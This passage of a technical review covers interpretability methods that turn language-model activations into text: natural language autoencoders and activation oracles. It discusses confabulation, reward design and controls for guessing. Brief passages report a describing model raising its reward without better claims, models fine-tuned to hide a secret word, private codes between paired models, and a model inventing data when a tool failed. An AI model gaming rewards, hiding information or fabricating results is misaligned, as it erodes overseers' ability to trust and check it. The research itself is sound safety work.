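Denamganaï used a harder test and got weaker results. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that each changed one or two claims. A judge had to rank the true account above the false ones. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched the result with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. With the NLA's description as evidence, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The Qwen descriptions were still good evidence of which conversation an account belonged to, with scores of 58% to 74%.

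The two tests differ in what they count as a detail. Lek and colleagues pair separate texts that have similar wording, and some of their questions concern grammar or tone. Denamganaï's false accounts keep the subject and nearly all the content, so only the altered facts show that they are false. A description may distinguish two similar texts without containing the fact that someone needs to check.

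### Does training make the descriptions less accurate?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because true claims contribute more to reconstruction than false ones. Lek and colleagues instead found that confabulation rose as FVE rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 in their three models.

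These correlations make the disagreement look larger than it is. They are based on an index that combines the share of unsupported claims, $R$, with the number of writing faults per description, $D$, each relative to its value after the supervised stage:

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R}{R_0} + \frac{D}{D_0}\right).$$

If the share of unsupported claims rose from 75% to 83% and the number of writing faults doubled, the index would rise from 1 to 1.55, almost entirely because of the writing faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing did get worse. Also, any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other.

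The share of unsupported claims did rise by itself, but by at most 11 percentage points. Lek and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which an NLA that was started normally made less plausible claims as training went on. The evidence for a moderate increase in open models is therefore fairly good. Claude models may behave differently because they are more capable or because their training was different. According to the forum post *Some observations about NLA explanations*, the NLAs for Claude used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and their descriptions are much better than those for open models, which mostly cover surface qualities of the text. The two teams also used different judges and texts, so nobody has compared the two groups of models under the same conditions.

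More training can also make descriptions less accurate about the kind of text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether descriptions revealed which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a passage of prose came from. Accuracy rose during the first 100 training steps and later declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. The descriptions were still useful after 500 steps. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B named the period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the passage itself.

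### Why squared error rewards useful falsehoods

The reward depends on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, and a false detail can bring it closer. For the text about Korean records, the description "a historical text" might lead to a vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the original, and so an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. A description that names the wrong Korean chronicle might lead to a cosine of 0.8 and an error of only 0.4, because the name also implies Korea, a royal court and official records. The false description would then get the higher reward. The correct title might get a slightly higher reward still, but the describing model would first have to generate it.

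In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much the reward depends on individual claims. Dingeto replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, then recorded the drop in reconstruction quality. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when replaced. Paraphrasing a description barely lowered the score, but masking its content words destroyed the reconstruction, so the score depends mainly on the general meaning.

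The 2.1% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about $2.1/0.28 = 7.5\%$, which is still small.

Squared error can also fail to reward a true statement. For a given description $z$, many activations $H$ are possible, and the rebuilding model must choose one vector $u$ for all of them. If $\mu(z)$ is their average, the expected error is $2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu(z)$, which is lowest when $u$ points along $\mu(z)$. Lek and colleagues therefore get

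$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H - u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert.$$

A true description can lower the minimum possible error only if it changes the average of the activations that fit it. In one example, the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If it points right or left, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But right and left still average to zero, so the lowest possible error remains 2.

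Even a perfect reconstruction score wouldn't guarantee that a description is accurate. Denamganaï proved this with a case in which the describing model consistently swaps the meanings of words and the rebuilding model swaps them back. If "Korea" always stood for Peru and "Peru" for Korea, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a human reader would misunderstand any description that mentioned either country.

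Such private codes appeared in all five standard runs when Dingeto trained small NLAs on made-up stories and market scenes whose contents were known exactly. The rebuilding model relied on false wording that was of little use to another rebuilding model, trained separately.

However, private codes don't seem to be the main problem in the NLAs that Anthropic has trained on real text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the NLAs' descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï found that a rebuilding model from another NLA family could use the Qwen NLA's descriptions as well as the original could. The Gemma NLA showed some sign of a private code, but too little to explain its poor performance on false accounts.

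### Rewards that might reduce confabulation

Lek and colleagues address the problem of averages with a method called Flow-NLA. The rebuilding model receives the description along with a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x = aH + b\varepsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and it has to work out what the noise was. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might lie midway between right and up. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so it now improves the guess and earns a reward. The full reward adds up the errors over many noise levels, with $\lambda = \log(a^2/b^2)$ measuring how much of the signal remains:

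$$R = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon(x, \lambda, z)\rVert^2 \, d\lambda.$$

In all three models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims and hardly affected the answers to questions about the text:

| Model described | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard NLA | Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly: standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
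| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Most claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information, but it doesn't compare the description with the text, so false wording can still be rewarded if it helps the rebuilding model.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* rewards true claims directly. Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the text and with four possible continuations, and gives it a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The reward becomes

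$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2 + 0.0213 \times \frac{s-5}{4}.$$

The added term is small, but it accounts for about half the variation in reward because descriptions of the same activation differ so little in reconstruction error. Using the term only for the last 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training, made the claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

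The judge's reward made descriptions vague when it was used throughout training. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The standard NLA's description placed the event at UC Berkeley and also at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge's reward from the start produced a description of an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. The vague description is better for an observer who only wants to know the kind of text, but neither description helps identify the university.

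*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes the same two ways to fail. For a sentence about the Directors Guild of America Awards of March 2002, which Carl Reiner hosted, "An award ceremony was held" is too general, while a description with the wrong host or date is false. The paper proposes training a model on preferences between better and worse reconstructions of the source text. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text.

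A reward can also fail because the describing model learns to raise its score without improving its claims. When Dingeto rewarded claims that the reconstruction depended on, the score rose because the model merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the score counted. An independent check of the claims found no improvement.

Dingeto had more success changing the model that produces the activations. During its training, small added classifiers had to predict chosen words of the text from its activations, which kept those words easy to read. On Pythia-160M, this raised the share of stated words that were in the text from 6% to 44%. A probe on the same activations was more accurate than the written descriptions, and could rank their true claims above the false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The method works only for content the developers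 chose in advance, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless they keep the classifiers in place. It can't help an observer who has activations from a model someone else has already trained.

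## Does a language-model reader decode the activation or guess?

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. When it correctly answers that a text is a contract, it may have recovered this from the activation or guessed it from what it learned about texts in its own training. The unsupported claims in NLA descriptions raise the same doubt, but the doubt is easier to test with an oracle, because researchers can ask it the same question with the right activation, a wrong one or none.

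### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in December 2025. They start with a copy of the target model, the one whose activations they want to read. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

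$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length.

An untrained copy gives poor answers, so the team fine-tuned it on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | Task for the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about hidden instructions | 64,000 | Describe how the target model has to behave, for example in a formal tone |
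| Yes-or-no questions about texts | 336,000 | Answer questions such as "Is this a negative review?" |
| Neighbouring text | 600,000 | Write the tokens before or after the activations |

The questions about instructions come from a 2024 paper by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, who called the general task of answering questions about activations LatentQA. Karvonen and colleagues chose the neighbouring-text task because it is trivial for a model that is given the text but hard for one that has only activations. According to their paper's appendix, the oracle has to write up to 50 tokens, never including those the activations came from. It has to write earlier tokens in half of the examples and later tokens in the other half.

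### What oracles recover from a text

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven kinds of yes-or-no question that were not in the training data, using a single activation from near the end of each text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) followed the same procedure for Qwen2.5-7B and gives exact results for three of the seven kinds. The oracle was right 92.5% of the time about a text's language, 85.3% about the topic of a news item and 84.1% about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, where chance is 50%. These questions are easier than naming the topic outright, because the oracle only has to accept or reject a given topic, such as sports.

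Names and numbers are much harder. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* tested an oracle on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, using the activation at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also measured how often a model got the answers right with no context at all:

| Detail | Oracle | No context |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Main complaint | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Age, within two years | 0.33 | 0.20 |
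| Key medical finding | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Patient's name | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The oracle made 97% fewer errors than guessing did on patients' sex ($1 - 0.01/0.30$), but only 16% fewer on their age ($1 - 0.67/0.80$). It also invented a name for 99% of the patients. Someone who saw only the oracle's answers would have no reason to trust the correct ones about sex more than the confident ones about names.

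However, the same oracle didn't always do better on broad questions. On texts of up to 64 tokens from six collections, including Wikipedia and news, it scored 0.47 on questions about a detail and 0.38 on questions about the gist. The two kinds of question may differ in difficulty, and a specific question can reveal part of its answer.

### Reconstructed words and prior knowledge

Suppose an observer gives an oracle the activation at "defined", the last word of the Python error message, and asks what kind of text it comes from. The oracle might recover the words "is not defined" and infer the kind of text from them. Researchers call this text inversion. It is a success for an observer who doesn't have the text, because the words came from the activation.

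A reader that only repeats the text is a problem for researchers who already have the text and want to know how the model is reasoning about it. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, give the example of a model that has just written about modular arithmetic. If the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may only be repeating words that the researchers could have read themselves. By Denamganaï's definition, a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the conversation only on facts that are in the activations but not in the conversation, such as a secret that developers have fine-tuned into the model.

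The oracle can also supply an answer from what it learned in training. If it recovers the name of a country, it can name the country's currency, even if the text doesn't mention money and the target model hasn't computed anything about it. The answer is true, but it isn't evidence about the text or the target model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the target model represents several clues that a user is Irish but hasn't combined them. The oracle might combine them itself, and the researchers would then wrongly attribute the inference to the target model.

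### Testing readers on invented people

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether readers provide any information beyond the input and their own knowledge. They published the first version in September 2025, before activation oracles existed, and a later one at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They studied two older methods: Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an unmodified model, and fine-tuning a model on the LatentQA data.

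Their first test used facts that earlier papers had used to evaluate such readers. There were six kinds of question, including a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. Li and colleagues compared the readers with an unmodified copy of the same model that received the text itself:

| Method | What it receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on LatentQA | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
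| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Unmodified model | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither reader did better on average than the model given the text, so the test doesn't require any information that only the activations contain. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's layer 15 activations, and had the unmodified Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama scored 0.64 on average this way, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA reader on the same layer. Reconstructing the text would therefore be enough to explain the reader's score, but the result doesn't show that the reader worked that way.

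For the second test, the team fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. The questions named the person but not the attributes, so a reader couldn't find the answers in the text. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so that someone with an Egyptian name was likely to come from Egypt. The LatentQA reader for Llama named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when they used made-up names and attributes. With the shuffled attributes, the reader's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned, so it had evidently been guessing from the names.

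The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the facts may not have been easy to find in the activations. In a related dataset with at most ten options per attribute, a linear probe was right only 25% of the time on average. Another comparison on that dataset provides stronger evidence. When Li and colleagues trained the reader itself on the made-up facts, it answered 24% of questions correctly from a target model that had learned the same facts, and 27% from one that had never seen them. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, but the target model's knowledge made no visible difference.

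Activation oracles, which are trained more broadly, do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of the test and found that their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues also tested an oracle on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

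*Verbalizing Activation Differences* checks such results by counting how often descriptions of one model mention another model's word. These false hits were rare for most words, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models that had a different word. A high score for the "book" model is therefore partly due to the reader mentioning books too often. But guessing can't explain every success. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one NLA to three models with different secret words, and the NLA gave a different answer for each model even though the prompt was identical.

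### The same words in different contexts

Jakkli and colleagues tried the published oracles for Qwen3 on tasks that matter for AI safety and found them hard to use. Of the answers about a model's reasoning, 49.4% were vague or generic, and specific ones were often invented. In one case, the model was calculating how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, but the oracle's answer described the model as considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

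One of their tests separated the words from the context. They gave Qwen3-32B logic puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and collected 54 short passages of its reasoning that didn't reveal which, such as "No, because it's a". The model processed the same words after each version of the puzzle, and the oracle received the activations for those words. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions when asked whether information was missing. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the activations almost surely differed, so the oracle failed to use the difference.

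In another test, Jakkli and colleagues changed the model's earlier reasoning but kept the words at which they took the activations. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and each time it repeated a keyword from just before those words. They count this against the oracle, because it may have recovered text instead of the model's reasons for reconsidering. But the result is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to recover the text. In one case the activations came only from a full stop and the word "Wait", and the oracle still detected that the preceding text was about checking digits rather than algebra.

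Predicting nearby tokens gives similar evidence. The oracle's F1 was 0.45 for previous tokens and 0.38 for later ones, compared with 0.20 and 0.30 for an ordinary language model that received only the words at the same positions. The oracle's advantage is larger for previous tokens, which the activations can record but the ordinary model has to guess.

On politically censored topics, however, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge, and were sometimes better without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the paper based on this work, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

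In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix some of these problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. They also trained the oracle on text that the target model had written, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the added vectors. Together, these changes raised the score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310.

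The new questions also led the oracle to make more specific claims, so at first it made more false ones. With the other changes, its score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The oracle hallucinated less as it received activations from more tokens, which fits the finding that details are often spread over several positions.

It is still unclear how much the activations contribute. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the same task with the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They say they aren't certain enough of this result to treat it as strong evidence.

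### A governing-law clause that isn't in the contract

Many contracts contain a clause stating which country's or state's law applies to them. The following invented contract doesn't:

> This Agreement is between Northfield Dairy and Hale Logistics. The Carrier shall collect the goods by 6 a.m. each weekday. Either party may end this Agreement by giving sixty days' written notice.

Suppose an observer takes the activation at the final full stop and asks an oracle to describe the text. It answers: "a commercial contract with a termination clause, governed by the laws of Delaware". The first part is right and the second is made up. The observer can't tell this from the answer, because a real contract could easily say it. Three controls would help:

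| Control | If "Delaware" is a guess | If the oracle can read the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Use the activation of another contract, governed by New York law | Still "Delaware" | "New York" |
| Give an ordinary model the words "a commercial contract" and ask which law applies | Often "Delaware" as well | No particular match with the oracle's answers |
| Add a New York clause before the last sentence | Still "Delaware" | "New York" |

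For the first control, the observer needs many contracts and shuffles their activations, so that the oracle answers each question from the wrong contract. If $p_k$ is the share of contracts for which $k$ is the correct answer, and $q_k$ is how often the oracle gives that answer, the expected accuracy after shuffling is

$$\sum_k p_k q_k.$$

Suppose 40% of the contracts choose Delaware, 30% choose New York and 30% have no clause, while the oracle answers "Delaware" 70% of the time, "New York" 20% and "no clause" 10%. Shuffling then gives

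$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.37.$$

If the oracle is right 40% of the time with the correct activations, nearly all of that accuracy comes from guessing. The observer has to shuffle activations only among contracts. If it were given activations from recipes, the oracle would stop answering "Delaware" only because it no longer detected a contract, and the drop in accuracy would look like evidence that it had been reading the clause.

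The second control, the text-only reader, shows where a guess could come from. If an ordinary model told only that the text is a contract also tends to answer "Delaware", the oracle could produce that answer by getting only the kind of text from the activation. The observer can also give the ordinary model the last few words of the contract, to see what text inversion could achieve, and then the whole contract, to confirm that the correct answer is "not stated". A match between the oracle and the text-only reader doesn't prove that the oracle guessed, because many contracts do choose Delaware.

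Matched texts are the most direct of the three controls. Lek and colleagues tested NLAs with pairs of similar texts, but here the observer can change just one detail. The new clause has to come before the last sentence, so that it can affect the activation at the final full stop while the last sentence stays the same in every version, as in the puzzle experiment.

The observer should compare at least three versions: one with a Delaware clause, one with a New York clause and one with neither. An oracle might correctly answer "New York" for the second and still make up "Delaware" for the third. It could then read the clause when there is one, but not recognize when it is missing. If the oracle answers "Delaware" for all three, it isn't using the clause, although a probe trained to detect governing law might still find that information in the activation.

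Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. On one task where the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83. When asking, for example, whether a contract has a governing-law clause, the observer should therefore compare these scores across the matched contracts instead of relying on the oracle's answer.

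Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words and found that the oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were right. When the oracles wrote freely, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best guide. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which left 19.4% of the cases. But agreement doesn't rule out guessing, because an oracle can make the same guess every time. If it strongly associates contracts with Delaware, all twenty samples may contain the same invented clause.

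Another option is the method from *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, which answers questions from a reconstruction of the text. The observer can check whether the reconstructed contract contains a governing-law clause. On the patient summaries, this method invented a name in 10% of cases, compared with 99% for the activation oracle. It gave the right name in only 3% of cases, so it mostly left names out. Extra training made it better at identifying the patients' complaints but lowered its accuracy on their sex from 0.96 to 0.70, the same as with no context.

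## Why is the kind of text easier to recover than its details?

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, an activation oracle gave the right sex for 99% of patients and the right name for 1%. The gap could have several causes. The oracle has to pick a name from thousands of possibilities, but a sex from only two. Words such as "she" and "her" can recur throughout a text, while a name may occur only once. Some properties of a text are useful for nearly every later prediction a language model makes, and others for hardly any. The methods for reading activations may also detect some differences better than others. The effects of fewer alternatives and of repetition can be derived mathematically, given certain assumptions. The evidence for the role of prediction comes mostly from experiments with small models and artificial data.

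### How many bits each answer takes

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of $M$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 M$ bits, so naming one of five equally likely genres takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. Identifying a text's exact words takes far more bits. If a good language model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, each token carries about 3 bits and a text of 20 tokens carries about 60.

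Fano's inequality turns these numbers into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the idea roughly as follows. Let $V$ be the true answer, $\hat V$ the reader's answer and $P_e$ the probability that they differ. To find out $V$ once we have $\hat V$, we can first ask whether the reader was right, which takes at most one bit. If it was wrong, we still have to find the right answer among the other $M-1$ options. The remaining uncertainty is therefore limited:

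$$H(V \mid \hat V) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(M-1),$$

where $H_2(P_e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the reader was right. For equally likely options, this leads to

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I(V;\hat V) + 1}{\log_2 M},$$

where $I(V;\hat V)$ is the number of bits the reader has extracted about $V$. A reader that extracts 10 bits about a 60-bit text must fail at least $1 - 11/60 \approx 82\%$ of the time. The same 10 bits would be more than enough to name a genre:

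| What the reader has to name | Equally likely options | Bits | Minimum error rate with 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 5 | 2.3 | 0% |
| File name | 10,000 | 13.3 | 17% |
| Exact text of 20 tokens | $2^{60}$ | 60 | 82% |

The actual error rate can be much higher. A reader gets close to 82% only if its information is very uneven, for example if it recovers one text in six completely and learns nothing about the others. If it instead learned 10 bits about every text, the missing 50 bits would leave about $10^{15}$ candidates, and it would almost never identify the right text.

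Approximate answers are easier to recover than exact ones. In Scarlett and Cevher's version of the formula for approximate answers, an answer counts as correct for up to $N$ texts, and $M/N$ replaces $M$. If any of $2^{40}$ texts with a similar meaning is acceptable, the reader has to supply only 20 bits, and the minimum error rate falls from 82% to 45%. A genre label is an extreme case because, with five equally common genres, each label is correct for a fifth of all texts.

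This calculation doesn't explain why a reader would get only 10 bits when a vector from Mistral-7B can hold 65,536 at the usual 16-bit precision. It also doesn't guarantee that a reader with 10 bits can name the genre, because all 10 might be about the last few words.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence of a limit on how much information the activations themselves can hold. It estimated the entropy of the last token's hidden states, a measure of how much they vary from text to text. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, after more tokens in deeper layers. The paper interprets this as a fixed bandwidth for each layer. But the inputs were series of examples from a film-review dataset, so later examples may have added little new information. An entropy estimate can also miss the tiny differences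 that make exact inversion possible.

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, compared coarse and fine labels directly. They used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. They fitted it once with 20 topics and once with 100, and trained linear probes to predict each text's mixture from a language model's activations. The probes named the main topic this often:

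| Texts and model | 20 topics | 100 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, best trained model | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Wikipedia articles, untrained GPT-2 | 58.1% | 32.9% |
| Newsgroup posts, best trained model | 62.9% | 43.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, untrained GPT-2 | 27.3% | 13.8% |

Finer labels lowered the score in every row. Some of the drop may come from the labels themselves, because two topics are more likely to nearly tie for first place when there are 100 to choose from. The kind of text mattered at least as much as the number of options, since the probes did better with 100 topics on Wikipedia than with 20 on informal newsgroup posts.

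### Repeated clues

Suppose a text belongs to one of two equally common genres, and each token provides a little evidence, $x_t$, about which. In genre A the evidence follows a bell curve with mean $+\mu$, in genre B one with mean $-\mu$, and both curves have standard deviation $\sigma$. If the tokens are independent, the best strategy is to add up the evidence from all $T$ tokens and guess A if the sum is positive. The guess is right with probability

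$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{T}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $\mu/\sigma = 0.23$, one token gives $\Phi(0.23) \approx 59\%$, and 100 tokens give $\Phi(2.3) \approx 99\%$. A clue hardly better than a coin toss thus becomes nearly decisive when it recurs throughout a passage.

Each token in this example carries about 0.04 bits of information about the genre. Scarlett and Cevher show that the total information from observations of this kind is at most the sum of the information from each one. A hundred tokens can therefore provide up to 4 bits in principle, and telling two genres apart takes only one bit.

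Averaging activations over many tokens makes a name that occurs only once harder to recover. Suppose that, at the name's own token, the signal distinguishing it from one alternative is three times the noise, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%$. Averaging 100 tokens divides this signal by 100 but the noise by only 10, so the accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.3) \approx 62\%$. The same averaging raises accuracy for the genre from 59% to 99%.

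Real tokens aren't independent. "Once upon a time" is one clue to a story, not four. If the evidence from any two tokens in the same text has a correlation of $\rho$, then $T$ tokens are worth only

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a small correlation costs a lot:

| Correlation between tokens | What 100 tokens are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 independent tokens | 99% |
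| 0.01 | 50 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 76% |

With a correlation of 0.1 between tokens, even an endless text would provide only as much evidence as ten independent tokens, giving an accuracy of 77%. In a story about a trial, for example, every page adds legal vocabulary, which repeats the same misleading clue. In most texts the correlation probably weakens with distance, so longer passages keep improving accuracy, but by less than they would if the tokens were independent.

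*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports both effects of averaging. In its experiments, an NLA described averages of Qwen3-8B's activations over windows of different widths. One test used versions of the model that keep a secret word. Descriptions from the start of the model's answer mentioned the word far more often than those from anywhere else, and wider windows steadily reduced the chance of recovering it. In another test, a tool was broken and the model made up the information it should have looked up. Descriptions from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the fabrication, and wider windows helped until they extended beyond the passage. Neither test is about genre, and the second gave very different results from one training run to another, but in both tests the effect of window width matched the calculation's prediction.

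Repeated clues can also help a reader that has only the last token's activation, if attention has already combined them there. The claim that attention does this for genre clues is an inference.

### What the model needs for prediction

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token. The genre of a text affects nearly every later token, whereas a file name matters mainly when the text is about to repeat it. Training should therefore favour activations that make the genre easy to use.

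Zhang and colleagues made this argument precise for topics, with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It applies to exchangeable sequences, whose probability stays the same if the items are reordered. Every such sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity $\theta$, such as the topic, and then drawn each word independently given $\theta$. The best prediction of the next word is then

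$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\, d\theta.$$

With two topics, the integral is a sum. Suppose the words so far make law 95% likely and cookery 5%, and that "court" makes up 0.4% of the words in legal texts and 0.01% in recipes. The probability that the next word is "court" is

$$0.95 \times 0.004 + 0.05 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0038.$$

The earlier words affect this prediction only through the 95% and the 5%. A model that predicts perfectly has to behave as if it had computed those two numbers, and could then discard the words.

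Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real text is not exchangeable, but argue that the theorem should hold approximately because topic depends little on word order. This argument is weaker for genre, since a recipe and a story about cooking can share most of their words. Zhang and colleagues also suggest extending the argument to a text's author, so it isn't specific to broad labels.

The researchers first tested the idea on artificial texts, each a bag of 100 words drawn from five made-up topics. A linear probe on a small transformer identified the main topic 82.8% of the time, compared with 87% for LDA, which has the correct structure built in. A classifier trained directly on word vectors reached 85.8%, so the words alone were almost enough. To check whether the transformer had learned anything, the researchers trained five models on five datasets with different topics. Probes did well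 only when the test texts came from the dataset their model had been trained on, so the models had learned the topics of their own data rather than just giving each word a distinct vector.

In newsgroup posts, probes also recovered the topic more accurately at positions where the model predicted the next token better. This held after the researchers controlled for position and for how predictable each post was overall. The result fits the prediction argument, though clear passages could make both tasks easier.

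Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, extended the argument beyond topics. They call a summary $s$ of the sequence predictive sufficient if

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})),$$

so that someone with the summary can predict as well as someone with the whole sequence. Their clearest experiment used sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. They trained a three-layer transformer with 128 numbers per vector to predict the next number. From the vector at the tenth position, a probe recovered the mean and spread of the sequence well. It also recovered the tenth number itself perfectly, but not the nine before it, although 128 numbers leave plenty of room to store ten. This small model thus shows the same pattern as the large ones, with an accurate summary, an accurate latest token and poorly readable earlier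 details.

Another experiment tested whether a summary stays readable once it is out of date. It ran the transformer on sequences generated by a process with four hidden states. A probe identified the most likely next state from the current vector 90.8% of the time. One token later, when that forecast was no longer useful for prediction, the probe recovered it from the new vector only 66.6% of the time, with large differences between runs.

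The same study also found evidence against the number of options as the main explanation. The points in each sequence all came from one of 784 possible rectangles, so identifying the rectangle takes 9.6 bits, about four times as many as identifying one of five genres. After 50 points, a probe picked the right rectangle 99.5% of the time. So even a fine-grained property can be easy to read if every later token depends on it.

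None of this shows that training removes details. The complete text is also a predictive sufficient summary, and a model could keep the topic and every name as well. The argument needs some additional pressure to discard what is not useful. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, look for it with the information bottleneck, a theory in which the ideal representation $Z$ of an input $X$ minimises

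$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $Y$ is the text to be predicted and $\beta$ sets how much each bit about $Y$ is worth. While OLMo2 7B was learning, its activations first gained information about the text to come and then lost information about the input. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters had trouble compressing late in training.

"Lost" may be too strong a word here, because Conklin and colleagues estimated information from the rough direction of each vector, mostly for single tokens and never for contexts longer than four tokens. Their estimate misses the fine differences that inversion uses, and it doesn't measure genre. They also note that earlier researchers, studying simpler networks, questioned whether compression generally occurs or is necessary for good performance.

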